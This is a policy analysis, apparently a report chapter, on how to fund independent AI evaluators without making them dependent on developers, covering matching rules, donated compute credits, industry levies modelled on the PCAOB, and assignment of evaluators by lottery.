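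The rule protects Congress's control over spending. Without it, an agency whose budget Congress had cut could raise money from the companies it oversees. Britain has a similar rule, under which departments normally hand their income to the Treasury unless Parliament lets them keep it.

One exception is the US Department of Commerce, which contains CAISI and has legal authority to accept gifts that support its work. But a separate criminal law generally forbids outsiders from adding to a federal employee's salary for official duties, so developers could not top up CAISI salaries to compete with their own. The Health Effects Institute avoids these problems because it is a separate non-profit, so the vehicle makers' payments to it never enter the EPA's accounts.

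Congress has also created non-profit foundations that raise private money to support particular agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration each have one. Donors can legally give through a foundation and still have an interest in the result. In 2018 the NIH stopped a $100 million trial on the health effects of moderate drinking, for which alcohol companies had pledged about two-thirds of the money through the NIH's foundation. An internal review had found that NIH staff courted the industry and that their early contacts appeared to bias the case for the trial towards showing a benefit.

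CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has no foundation of this kind. On 1 April 2025, members of both parties introduced House and Senate bills to create a Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). An attempt in the previous Congress failed despite support from four former NIST directors, according to FedScoop.

The new proposal has made little visible progress. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) listed the Senate bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

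According to a Congress.wiki summary, NIST could transfer money to the foundation each year, and the foundation would have its own board, independent audits and rules on conflicts of interest. If it supported CAISI, those rules would need to cover what the foundation's staff may promise a developer whose model CAISI is testing. The alcohol trial suggests that the danger begins with the first conversations about money, before anyone signs a gift agreement.

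### Three matching rules

A matching rule sets how much a government pays as private contributions rise or fall, so it also determines how much funding an institute loses when one company leaves. The table shows the effect on the example institute when a company that gives $20 million a year withdraws. The last column assumes that an adverse finding makes withdrawal 50 percentage points more likely and that three years of funding are at stake.

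| Matching rule | Before: private + government | After: private + government | Annual loss to the institute | Expected loss from an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | $50m + $50m | $30m + $30m | $40m | $60m |
| Government match capped at $30m | $70m + $30m | $50m + $30m | $20m | $30m |
| Government replaces lost private money | $50m + $50m | $30m + $70m | $0 | $0 |

When the government matches private contributions equally, private funders have a good reason to contribute, because each dollar brings in another. But matching also doubles the power of a company that threatens to leave, since the departure of a company that provides 20% of the budget would remove 40%. The government could avoid this doubling by paying a fixed sum, such as $50 million, whatever the companies contribute, though they would then have less reason to join.

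With the capped match, the government keeps paying its full $30 million until private contributions fall below that amount, so the institute loses only the first company's contribution when that company leaves. But if two more companies each withdrew $20 million, private contributions would fall to $10 million and the government would also cut its payment to $10 million, leaving the institute with a fifth of its original budget. The cap also means developers provide 70% of the money at the start, which gives them considerable power if they act together.

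The guarantee protects the institute best, but it weakens the companies' reason to pay. Each company knows that the institute will survive without its money, and if they all left, the government would have to pay the full $100 million. An American agency also generally can't promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so a guarantee for future years would depend on later budgets. A single withdrawal would raise the government's share to 70% and make the institute more dependent on ministers or Congress.

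A temporary guarantee would balance these risks better. If the government replaced the $20 million for two years and then stopped, the expected loss over three years would be $10 million, and the institute would have time to find another funder. To discourage companies from leaving at public expense, the agreement could require a year's notice and make the departing company pay during that year. The guarantee should apply whatever reason a company gives for leaving, because a developer that leaves over a harsh report can say it left for budget reasons.

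## Computing, credits and model access given instead of cash

Some of the largest recent contributions to AI research in Britain have come as computing and model credits rather than cash. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised $250 million of computing over five years. Ten days later OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million, largely in model credits. An institute that accepts such gifts can run more experiments, but it may come to rely on a supplier whose products it has to criticise.

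### Why companies give what they sell

A developer normally charges more for using its models than it costs to run them, so giving away £1 of use costs it less than £1. The gift costs almost nothing if the developer's machines would otherwise be idle, but may cost nearly the full price if they are busy and it displaces paying customers. Gifts in kind also get researchers used to the donor's products, and the donor can announce the gifts at list price.

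NVIDIA plans to pay for the donated computing through British members of its cloud partner programme, so some of the money will also go to companies that buy its chips. The computing may be just as useful to researchers. In September 2025, NVIDIA said that it and partners such as Nscale and CoreWeave would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres, with up to 120,000 of its processors (NVIDIA, 2025).

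Credits cannot be used to pay salaries and may expire on a fixed date, and the developer can switch off an account within minutes. If the developer doubles its prices, £100 million of credits buys half as much, even though the developer has kept its pledge.

Most credits work only with the donor's products, which may affect what an institute studies. The example institute makes 5,000 test attempts on each model, at a cost of $250,000 to $1.75 million. With credits from one developer, it could test that developer's models for free but would have to pay cash to test a rival's, so it might test the donor's models more thoroughly.

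### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 as part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative. The initiative also includes £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing countermeasures. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the government's description of the lab and its backers.

| Contributor | Stated value | Contribution |
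|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None given | Joint research and possible access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | None given | Access to its biology models, and technical expertise |

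Some press reports give the wrong currency. The *Business Standard* version of Reid's article lists 100 million euros of public money and 200 million euros of credits, but it converts the first sum to $134 million, which matches £100 million at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The government also wants philanthropists to contribute. It has not said whether the lab will be a company or a charity, who will appoint its board, or whether its donors' employees may join the committee. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government also did not name a director, a site or a start date.

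The announcement also gives no period for the £100 million, and no expiry date or withdrawal terms for the credits. To use £200 million of credits within two years, the lab would need to spend £100 million a year on the two companies' products, compared with £20 million a year over ten years. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's contribution will be staff time.

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a programme that will provide access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI covers the cost of access and vets the outside developers who take part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the vaccine coalition CEPI, which is applying the model to an Ebola outbreak.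 OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, so a participant that lost its place could not simply buy access as an ordinary customer.

The lab's conflict of interest is fairly mild for now because it will start by detecting outbreaks and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments, not by judging its donors' models. But its remit also covers biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that a donor's model could help someone make a pathogen, they would have to report on the company that supplied their main research tool. The government could prepare for this by leaving such assessments to the AI Security Institute.

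### NVIDIA's pledge to British researchers

NVIDIA will provide computing that it values at $50 million a year for research on the safety and security of AI agents and robots. Most of it will go to the wider British research community. Imperial College London will get a share, as will two new laboratories, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). NVIDIA has not yet agreed on the cloud companies, the technical design or the commercial terms.

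Some of the research will use NVIDIA's own products, including OpenShell, software that runs AI agents inside security controls. A researcher who reported a serious security flaw in OpenShell would be criticising the company that paid for the computing. NVIDIA would probably welcome a private warning, but might be less pleased by a paper recommending a competitor's software.

The government will also provide up to £60 million over six years for BOLD and SOFAIR together, plus access to computing worth tens of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. The cash averages about $13 million a year, compared with NVIDIA's $50 million a year of computing, although that gift will serve many other groups too. UKRI, the government's research funding agency, will initially give each laboratory about £8 million and decide on the rest after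 an assessment in autumn 2026.

### What £200 million of credits is worth

A gift of credits can be valued in at least three ways: at the list price an ordinary customer would pay, at what the giver spends to provide the service, or at the most the receiver would have paid for it in cash.

The companies have not published what their credits cost them, so this example assumes 30% of list price. At that rate, £200 million of credits would cost the companies £60 million, and Anthropic's maximum contribution would cost it about £30 million ($40 million). Anthropic had more than $12 billion of operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA, so its contribution would cost at most about 0.3% of that year's expenses.

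The credits' value to the lab depends on how much computing it needs. The example institute spends $35 million on computing for every $65 million on everything else. At that ratio, £100 million spent on staff and premises would go with about £54 million of computing. Biological research may need more, but £200 million of credits is nearly four times as much. Suppose the lab would have paid full price for the first £50 million of credits and only 20 pence in the pound for the other £150 million, which it would use for less important work. The credits would then be worth £80 million to it.

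If funders receive votes in proportion to their contributions, the choice of measure affects each funder's share of the votes. The government has not announced such a rule for the lab, but the table shows what would happen under one.

| Measure | Value of the credits | Companies' share of votes | Government's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | £200 million | 67% | 33% |
| Value to the lab | £80 million | 44% | 56% |
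| Cost to the givers | £60 million | 38% | 63% |

If contributions were valued at list price, the companies would control the lab, even though on these assumptions they contributed much less than the government. List price is a poor basis for votes because the seller sets it. A developer could double its voting power by doubling its prices, without giving the lab anything more.

The giver's cost is a better measure of what it sacrificed, but outsiders cannot easily check it. An auditor would have to decide how to divide up the costs of chips and electricity, and whether to count lost sales. EU rules for joint research bodies rely on audited costs. The value to the receiver reflects the benefit more closely, but its managers would have to guess what they would have bought with cash, and they might overstate the value to please a donor.

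A sensible rule would count credits toward votes only once the institute has used them, and would value them at the giver's audited cost or their value to the receiver, whichever is lower. This would stop a company from gaining votes by giving credits that nobody needs. If the £200 million were worth only £40 million to the lab, the companies would have 29% of the votes. An institute that evaluates a donor's own models should give that donor no votes for its credits, however it values them.

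### Access for a test and credits for everything else

METR refuses payment from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, lists free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. She notes that developers provide it for specific evaluations, and that several also provide it for research when no evaluation is under way.

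Only the developer of an unreleased model can give an evaluator access to test it. This access should be free, because a developer that charged for it could discourage testing by raising the price. It should also be generous enough for the evaluator to finish its tests. Free access doesn't make the evaluator richer, because the evaluator can use it only for testing.

Credits for general work save the evaluator money. If METR's engineers use a free model to write software, METR does not have to pay for another one. The developer might cut off those credits after a harsh report, even if it still allowed formal evaluations. Credits are for general work if the evaluator would still need them after it stopped evaluating that developer, and it should treat such credits as a donation.

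METR has drawn this distinction publicly for some time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* lists non-public access and computing credits separately and calls for formal commitments on access. METR also partly separates the two in practice. For security reasons, it keeps its login credentials for public models apart from those for unreleased ones. Separate accounts for testing and general work would be a small further step and would let METR publish the value of each.

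Free credits can be large and poorly monitored. In March 2026, an attacker stole the key to one of METR's accounts for public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, a rate of about $10 million a year. METR did not notice at first because it was used to heavy traffic and error messages from its own tests. It also had no bill to check, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where possible.

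It is unclear how much METR depends on these gifts, because its funding page does not give their total value. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to replace some of the gifts. However, access to the earliest or least restricted versions of a model may not be for sale.

Free tokens did not prevent METR from criticising Anthropic in November 2026. According to Scripps News, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated this acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help others move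 faster. Outsiders can see that the redactions affected the report, but they cannot tell whether the free tokens did.

### Reducing dependence on a supplier

Credits can give a donor more influence than cash that costs it the same amount. Suppose a developer gives the example institute $20 million of credits a year, all of which the institute would have to replace with cash if the developer withdrew them. Withdrawing them would save the developer only about $6 million a year. A cash donor would have to give $20 million a year to have the same influence.

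An irrevocable commitment would reduce this influence. If an adverse finding made withdrawal 50 percentage points more likely, the institute's expected loss over three years would be $30 million. A binding three-year agreement that cut that increase to 2 points would reduce the expected loss to $1.2 million. The agreement would need to fix prices as well as the total, and let the institute carry unused credits forward. It should not stop a developer from disabling a stolen key, as METR's experience shows, but it should require the developer to issue a new one promptly. The institute would still face pressure as the agreement neared its end.

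Exchangeable credits would let the institute switch suppliers. Developers have little reason to exchange them at full value, because they would have to pay the rival supplier in cash. If OpenAI had to pay a competitor £100 million when its credits were exchanged, a gift that might have cost it £30 million would cost £100 million. It could keep its costs unchanged by exchanging each £1 of unused credits for 30 pence to spend elsewhere. Exchange is easier for ordinary computing, since several companies can run the same software on similar machines. NVIDIA has not settled its commercial terms, so British researchers could still ask for the right to move between its cloud partners, which would protect them from any one cloud company's decisions but leave them exposed to NVIDIA's.

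A donor could also give cash equal to what its credits cost to provide. The biosecurity lab would then receive £60 million in cash instead of £200 million of credits, which the earlier example valued at £80 million. The lab could hire more people but would be worse off overall. A mixture would work better. If the companies gave £45 million in cash and £50 million of credits, which would cost them £15 million to provide, they would still spend £60 million, but the gift would be worth £95 million to the lab. Companies may resist because they would have to announce a gift of £95 million instead of £200 million.

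Publicly owned computing reduces the need for credits. Britain already has Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that UKRI funded. An evaluator could use a machine like this to test models with openly downloadable weights, analyse results and run its own software, and no developer could cut off its access over an unwelcome report. But the government would decide who gets time on the machine, and evaluators might have to compete with British start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're doubling compute access for the UK's most ambitious AI startups* promises those companies more public computing.

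NVIDIA's *The AI Makers* notes that Isambard-AI also runs on NVIDIA processors. Buying chips creates less dependence than accepting credits, because the owner can keep using the chips if its relationship with the manufacturer breaks down. But it will still need a supplier when they wear out or become too slow. A public supercomputer also can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights, so an institute with plenty of its own computing would still need permission to test the models that most concern it.

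## Industry fees paid into a common fund

An institute can avoid depending on one company by drawing on a pooled fund, in which several payers contribute and a manager whom no single payer controls spends the money. Anthropic has said pooled money would be a better long-term source than the fee it pays Accenture directly. How much a pool helps depends mostly on whether a company can stop paying and on who picks the evaluator.

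### Voluntary payments, opt-in fees and levies

Companies can pay for evaluation in four ways, which differ in how easily a payer can react to a harsh report.

| Payment | Can a company refuse? | Who sets the amount | What it can do after a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | Yes, at any time | The company | Stop giving |
| Opt-in fee | Yes, by staying out of the scheme | The scheme | Leave and lose the benefits of membership |
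| Levy | No, if it meets the legal definition | A law or regulator | Keep paying, or lobby to change the law |
| Payment for a particular audit | Yes, unless the law requires an audit | The company and the evaluator | Hire somebody else next time |

An opt-in scheme has to offer developers something in return for the fee. fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Fathom's plan for licensed verification organisations, which developers would opt into for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Suppose a similar scheme charged a developer $50 million a year and saved it $80 million in insurance and legal risk. The developer would have good reason to stay. But if it failed verification and lost those savings, it would be paying $50 million for nothing. It would therefore have most reason to leave just after evaluators had found something serious. A scheme could prevent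 this by requiring developers to join for several years at a time and keep paying regardless of what evaluators find.

### How a levy works, step by step

The best American precedent for a levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The board registers and inspects the firms that audit listed companies, writes standards for them and disciplines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supervises the board.

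The law first has to define who pays. The accounting board charges listed companies and registered brokers and dealers. Its "accounting support fee" for 2026 is $306.0 million, with $280.3 million from companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). An AI levy could borrow a definition that Anthropic has proposed for safety duties. It covers developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At a rate of 0.1% of revenue, a company that crossed the $500 million line would owe about $500,000, which is too little to make it deliberately stay below the line.

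The next choice is the base, the quantity that determines each payer's share. The accounting board uses market value. A company with 1% of the payers' combined market value would owe about $2.8 million for 2026. Stock exchanges publish the market value of listed companies every day, but some leading AI developers are private. Revenue is a more practical base for them, though a company like Google would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. A fee based on capital spending would charge little to a developer that rents its processors and a lot to the cloud company that owns them.

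A levy can then have either a fixed rate or a fixed total. The accounting board sets a total, which by law cannot exceed the expenses it may recover through the fee, and divides it among the payers. A fixed total is better for independence than a fixed rate. Suppose developers with a combined $100 billion of AI revenue pay the example institute 0.1%, and an adverse finding delays a product and costs one of them $5 billion in sales. With a fixed rate, the institute would lose $5 million a year because of its own report, whereas with a fixed total it would still receive $100 million and the other developers would pay slightly more.

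The accounting board bills companies itself, and its rules forbid an auditor to sign a clean opinion for a company whose fee is overdue. An AI levy could make payment a condition of releasing a new model. It would be better for a tax office or another separate body to collect the levy, so that evaluators don't have to seek payment from a developer while asking it for access. A levy brings in nothing until the first bills go out, so the accounting board needed an advance to get started.

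Whoever approves an institute's budget has a good deal of power over it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that took ten months. The board outlined its plans in March 2025, received guidance from the SEC and submitted a preliminary budget. SEC staff questioned the figures, and on 26 November the SEC replied with a "passback" letter. The board adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. The board must ask the SEC before spending outside the approved budget and send it written updates every quarter.

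As a result, the board's budget for 2026 fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the fee fell by 18.4%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended close control of the budget by saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Although the board's money comes from companies, the White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to it, and the board had to set aside $20.6 million in 2026.

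There is no sign that the SEC made these cuts to punish a finding, but an AI institute would have to consider that its own budget might be cut for that reason. If an adverse finding made a 10% budget cut 50 percentage points more likely, the example institute would expect to lose $15 million over three years, five times the expected loss from a funder that provides half the budget under a long contract. Approving the budget for several years at a time would reduce the risk.

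The accounting board is a poor model for choosing AI evaluators, because listed companies still choose their own auditors and pay them directly. The levy pays only for supervising the auditors. If AI policy copied this arrangement, Anthropic would go on paying Accenture, and a public body would inspect Accenture's work. *Financial Assurance*, part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, includes a similar suggestion from public comments for oversight boards that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Such a board would probably catch some bad evaluations and would cost less than paying for every evaluation, but evaluators would still want to keep the companies they evaluate as clients.

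The last step is to set up a way to hear complaints from developers who dispute a bill or a finding, and from evaluators who want to report interference. The common-fund plan that Tech Policy Press published in July 2025 would give evaluators a protected channel for such reports and penalise companies that retaliate. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could act if an evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly, and developers could challenge penalties through a fast court review.

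Complaints about findings will be the hardest to settle. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less certain as evaluations move from single models to systems of many interacting agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An appeals panel could order a second test and publish the results beside those of the first. If the panel could edit the original report, developers would have a reason to appeal every unwelcome finding.

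### Raising $100 million from three developers

Suppose the three developers that pay for the example institute earn $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion a year from AI. The table compares fees proportional to revenue with equal fees.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Revenue-based fee | Equal fee | Equal fee as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | $50.0m | $33.3m | 0.07% |
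| Middle | 30% | $30.0m | $33.3m | 0.11% |
| Smallest | 20% | $20.0m | $33.3m | 0.17% |

With the revenue-based fee, all three developers pay 0.1% of revenue. With equal fees, the smallest pays two and a half times the rate of the largest. Equal fees have some logic, since a test costs about the same whoever built the model, but they put newcomers at a disadvantage. A fourth developer with revenue of $1 billion would owe $25 million a year, or 2.5% of its revenue, compared with about $1 million under the revenue-based fee. Established developers might favor equal fees because they burden new competitors in this way.

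The revenue-based fee has its own weakness when payment is voluntary, because the institute depends most on the largest company. If that company left, the institute's income would fall to $50 million, compared with $66.7 million under equal fees. To restore the full budget, the two remaining developers would have to pay $60 million and $40 million under the revenue-based formula, or $50 million each under the equal one. If the middle developer thought the institute was worth only $45 million a year to it, it would leave under either formula. The smallest would then have to pay the whole $100 million, and the scheme would almost certainly collapse.

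The better fee formula depends on whether payment is compulsory. Suppose an adverse finding made the largest developer in a voluntary scheme 50 percentage points more likely to leave, with three years of funding at stake. The institute's expected loss would be $75 million with revenue-based fees and $50 million with equal fees. If a compulsory levy reduced the added chance to 2 points, allowing for a legal way out, the expected losses would be $3 million and $2 million. With losses that small, it makes sense to charge by revenue, which is fair to small developers. A voluntary fund might do better with more equal fees or a cap on the largest fee.

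### Three proposals for AI

Nobody has yet set up a levy of this kind for AI evaluation. Tech Policy Press, Anthropic and the Federation of American Scientists (a policy research group) have each published a plan that would make evaluators less dependent on the developers they evaluate.

| Question | Tech Policy Press (2025) | Anthropic (June 2026) | Federation of American Scientists (September 2026) |
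|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, above the size thresholds | No, they opt in |
| Where does the money come from? | Developers, with extra from philanthropy | Left open, with government or pooled money as options | An opt-in industry fee |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify? | The fund, and later accreditation bodies | Possibly a government licensing system | A federal clearinghouse |
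| Who picks the evaluator? | The fund | The developer, or possibly a lottery among highly rated evaluators | The clearinghouse |

The Tech Policy Press plan, by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, is the most specific about money. It suggests that developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It assumes annual capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion for each leading company, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. At that rate, funding the example institute's $100 million budget would require $200 billion of such spending. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money, and would move evaluators to a different developer after a set period.

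The plan relies on voluntary contributions. It calls for the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first payment, perhaps by enlarging its existing AI Safety Fund. The fixed percentage would make it harder for a company to disguise a reduced payment, but a company that disliked the fund's choice of evaluators could still stop contributing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a much larger role for the federal government. A clearinghouse would accredit and supervise private auditing firms and assign them to audits. An opt-in fee would pay for the system. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and their freedom to apply their own expertise. It concludes that Congress should make sure agencies can still oversee private evaluators,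 because agencies will probably be less able to act as neutral technical overseers themselves.

This reasoning raises a problem for the memo's own proposal. If presidents now have more influence over agencies, they would also have more influence over a federal clearinghouse, including its list of accredited auditors and its assignment of audits. Private firms would still write the reports, which should make it harder for an official to alter a finding, but an official could still drop a firm from the list. The clearinghouse would therefore need to publish its reasons whenever it refuses or drops a firm, and the firm would need a right to appeal to a court.

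Unlike the other two plans, Anthropic's framework would compel developers to take part. Within six months of the law passing, every covered developer would have to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. The framework is much vaguer about who pays. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, only asks governments and industry together to make sure evaluators have funding.

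The plans fit together fairly well. The legal duty Anthropic proposes would give developers a reason to stay in a fund, but it leaves open who chooses and pays the evaluators. A developer could meet the duty by choosing and paying its own, as Anthropic does now. A fund that hired the evaluators, as Tech Policy Press proposes, would settle that question.

### Evaluator shopping and assignment by lot

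Anthropic uses "evaluator shopping" to mean looking for the evaluator who will ask the least and judge most generously. Banks shopped for credit ratings in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had a lot to lose by being strict about structured finance products (securities backed by bundles of loans). The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* cites a report that rating these products provided 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007.

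Assigning evaluators by lot would make it much less rewarding for developers to shop for a lenient one. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick that one every time, while a lottery would assign it about one time in five. The effect on the other four may matter more, because they would no longer lose work by being strict. Random assignment was part of the package of changes that reduced false reporting in Gujarat.

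A lottery needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and some fields of AI testing do not yet have them. If only three groups could test a model for biological risks and two had ties to the developer, the third would get the job without a draw. The organiser would also need a separate draw for each skill, since a group that is good at cyber tests may know little about viruses. Anthropic suggests using random assignment particularly in high-stakes cases, which probably need the rarest skills.

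Whoever decides which evaluators enter the draw also gains power over who is chosen. In Anthropic's plan, that would be the government agency that rates evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Rating the reasoning is better than rating the conclusion, but an agency that disliked alarming reports could still mark them down as poorly argued. Evaluators would then have a reason to please the agency. Publishing each rating with its reasons would at least let other experts check for a pattern of bias.

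### What became of section 939F

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies in this way. In May 2010 the Senate passed a financial reform bill that included a proposal by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota. A new body would have chosen which agency gave each structured finance product its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, replaced the proposal with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea first.

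The law's wording let the SEC avoid changing how rating agencies are chosen. According to the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC had 24 months to complete a study and report to Congress. It then had to set up a system that would stop issuers from choosing the agency, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and with no deadline. It had to use the Senate's design unless it decided that another system would serve the public better.

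SEC staff finished the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, about five months late, and the commissioners took no position on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared three options: creating an assignment system, changing an existing programme to encourage ratings by agencies that the issuer had not hired, or finding other ways to pay agencies for accuracy. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described this as a call for more research before any decision.

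The staff had some good reasons for doubt. An issuer that disliked its assigned rating could still hire another agency for a second one, so shopping might continue. Some agencies might decline to join, and even if most joined, the market might work much as before. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted that assignment would stop issuers from shopping for lax standards but warned that the assigning body could have conflicts of its own, for example if its junior analysts hoped for better-paid jobs in investment.

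The SEC held its roundtable on 14 May 2013. The next year it adopted a large set of rules for rating agencies, including a requirement that issuers publish the findings of any outside checks on the loans behind their securities (SEC, 2014). It never set up the assignment system. The direct cause was that Congress had left the decision to the SEC. The staff's objections gave it reasons to wait, but none proved that assignment would fail, and a trial on a small part of the market could have tested several of them.

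A law on AI evaluators could avoid the same outcome by setting a default. For example, evaluators could be assigned by lottery starting two years after the law passes, unless the agency has set up a different independent system. The law could also partly address the problem of second opinions by letting developers hire other evaluators but requiring them to publish every evaluation they commission and say which one came from the lottery. Readers could then compare a lenient report with the assigned one.

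### The interests that developers share

A levy weakens each company's power over the institute but does not eliminate conflicts of interest, although supporters of pooling sometimes treat it as a cure. The Tech Policy Press plan says that cutting the commercial tie between a company and its assessor would help to keep oversight credible. In the three-developer example, even the company that provides half the money could do little to punish the institute on its own. But all three developers would still prefer a small budget and mild standards, and they could press for these together.

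Developers would probably care far more about the standards than the fee. Suppose the institute added a month-long test that delayed a model that would earn its developer $6 billion a year. The delay would cost the developer about $500 million in sales, ten times the largest annual fee in the example. Its competitors would face the same delay, so an industry that had accepted a $100 million levy without complaint might lobby hard over a single new test.

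American audit firms pooled their payments to a supervisor, but this did not make it secure. Before 2002 the profession's main supervisor was the Public Oversight Board, which the auditors' own professional body had set up and which depended on the profession for money. Its funding stopped while it was investigating whether audit firms were independent of their clients, and in January 2002 its members voted to close it. A letter to the Senate from CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, reproduces the board's explanation. The board cited the funding cut and slow progress on the reviews, but said the decisive event was the SEC's private talks with the profession about a replacement. The loss of funding was therefore only part of the cause.

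An AI levy would be compulsory, but it might still resemble that failed board more closely than the present one. Listed companies provide most of the present accounting board's money, but the board inspects auditors. A company has no strong reason to retaliate when inspectors criticise its auditor, and its shareholders may even be grateful. AI developers would both pay the levy and undergo the evaluations. This difference weakens the accounting board's survival as evidence for an AI levy.

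Even a compulsory fee lasts only as long as the law behind it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the SEC. Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the plan failed in June because the Senate's adviser on its rules found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill and would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority. The CFA Institute noted that audit firms had said nothing publicly about the plan and inferred that they supported it. Their silence is weak evidence of support, but the firms clearly had something to gain from a gap in supervision.

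Critics of the accounting board see the opposite danger, that a levy can make a body too secure. Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator* reports a complaint that the board's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025. Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* argues that the fee frees the board from the limits Congress places on ordinary agencies when it votes on their budgets. The SEC's cuts in 2026 suggest that the board is more constrained than Cato claims, but the concern is reasonable, because companies that cannot refuse to pay should have some protection against waste.

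A law creating an AI levy could let the budget rise each year with inflation and the number of models to be tested, and require the legislature to approve larger increases. Developers could comment publicly on the total budget but have no say in particular evaluations. The law could also charge part of the levy to large corporate customers, who have more reason than developers to want problems reported.

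## Special-purpose vehicles

A special-purpose vehicle is a legal entity that founders create to hold money or carry out one project, and whose assets and debts are separate from theirs. The vehicle holds an institute's money, signs its contracts and owes its debts, while a levy or shared budget determines who pays for the institute. For example, five developers could found a company only to run the example institute for five years.

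Founders can sometimes manage with a simpler arrangement.

| Arrangement | New legal entity? | Who owns the equipment | Who owes the debts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted account | No | The organisation holding the money | That organisation | When the money runs out |
| Fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that houses a project) | No | Usually the sponsor | Usually the sponsor | When either side ends the agreement |
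| Consortium contract | No | Each member owns its own | The members, as the contract divides them | On the contract's end date |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Yes | The vehicle | The vehicle | On a set date, or when the project is finished |
| Permanent institute | Yes | The institute | The institute | No planned end |

A restricted account is the quickest to open, but if the organisation holding the money goes bankrupt, its creditors may be able to claim it. A consortium contract can't employ anybody, so each member must supply its own staff. A special-purpose vehicle and a permanent institute may have the same legal form, such as a non-profit company, and differ only in purpose and expected lifespan.

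### How the law separates a vehicle from its founders

The details vary by country. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/2085* (2021) set up nine "joint undertakings" and covers them from creation to closure. These are partnerships between the EU and outside members, mostly from industry, in fields such as aviation, hydrogen and health. Each can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

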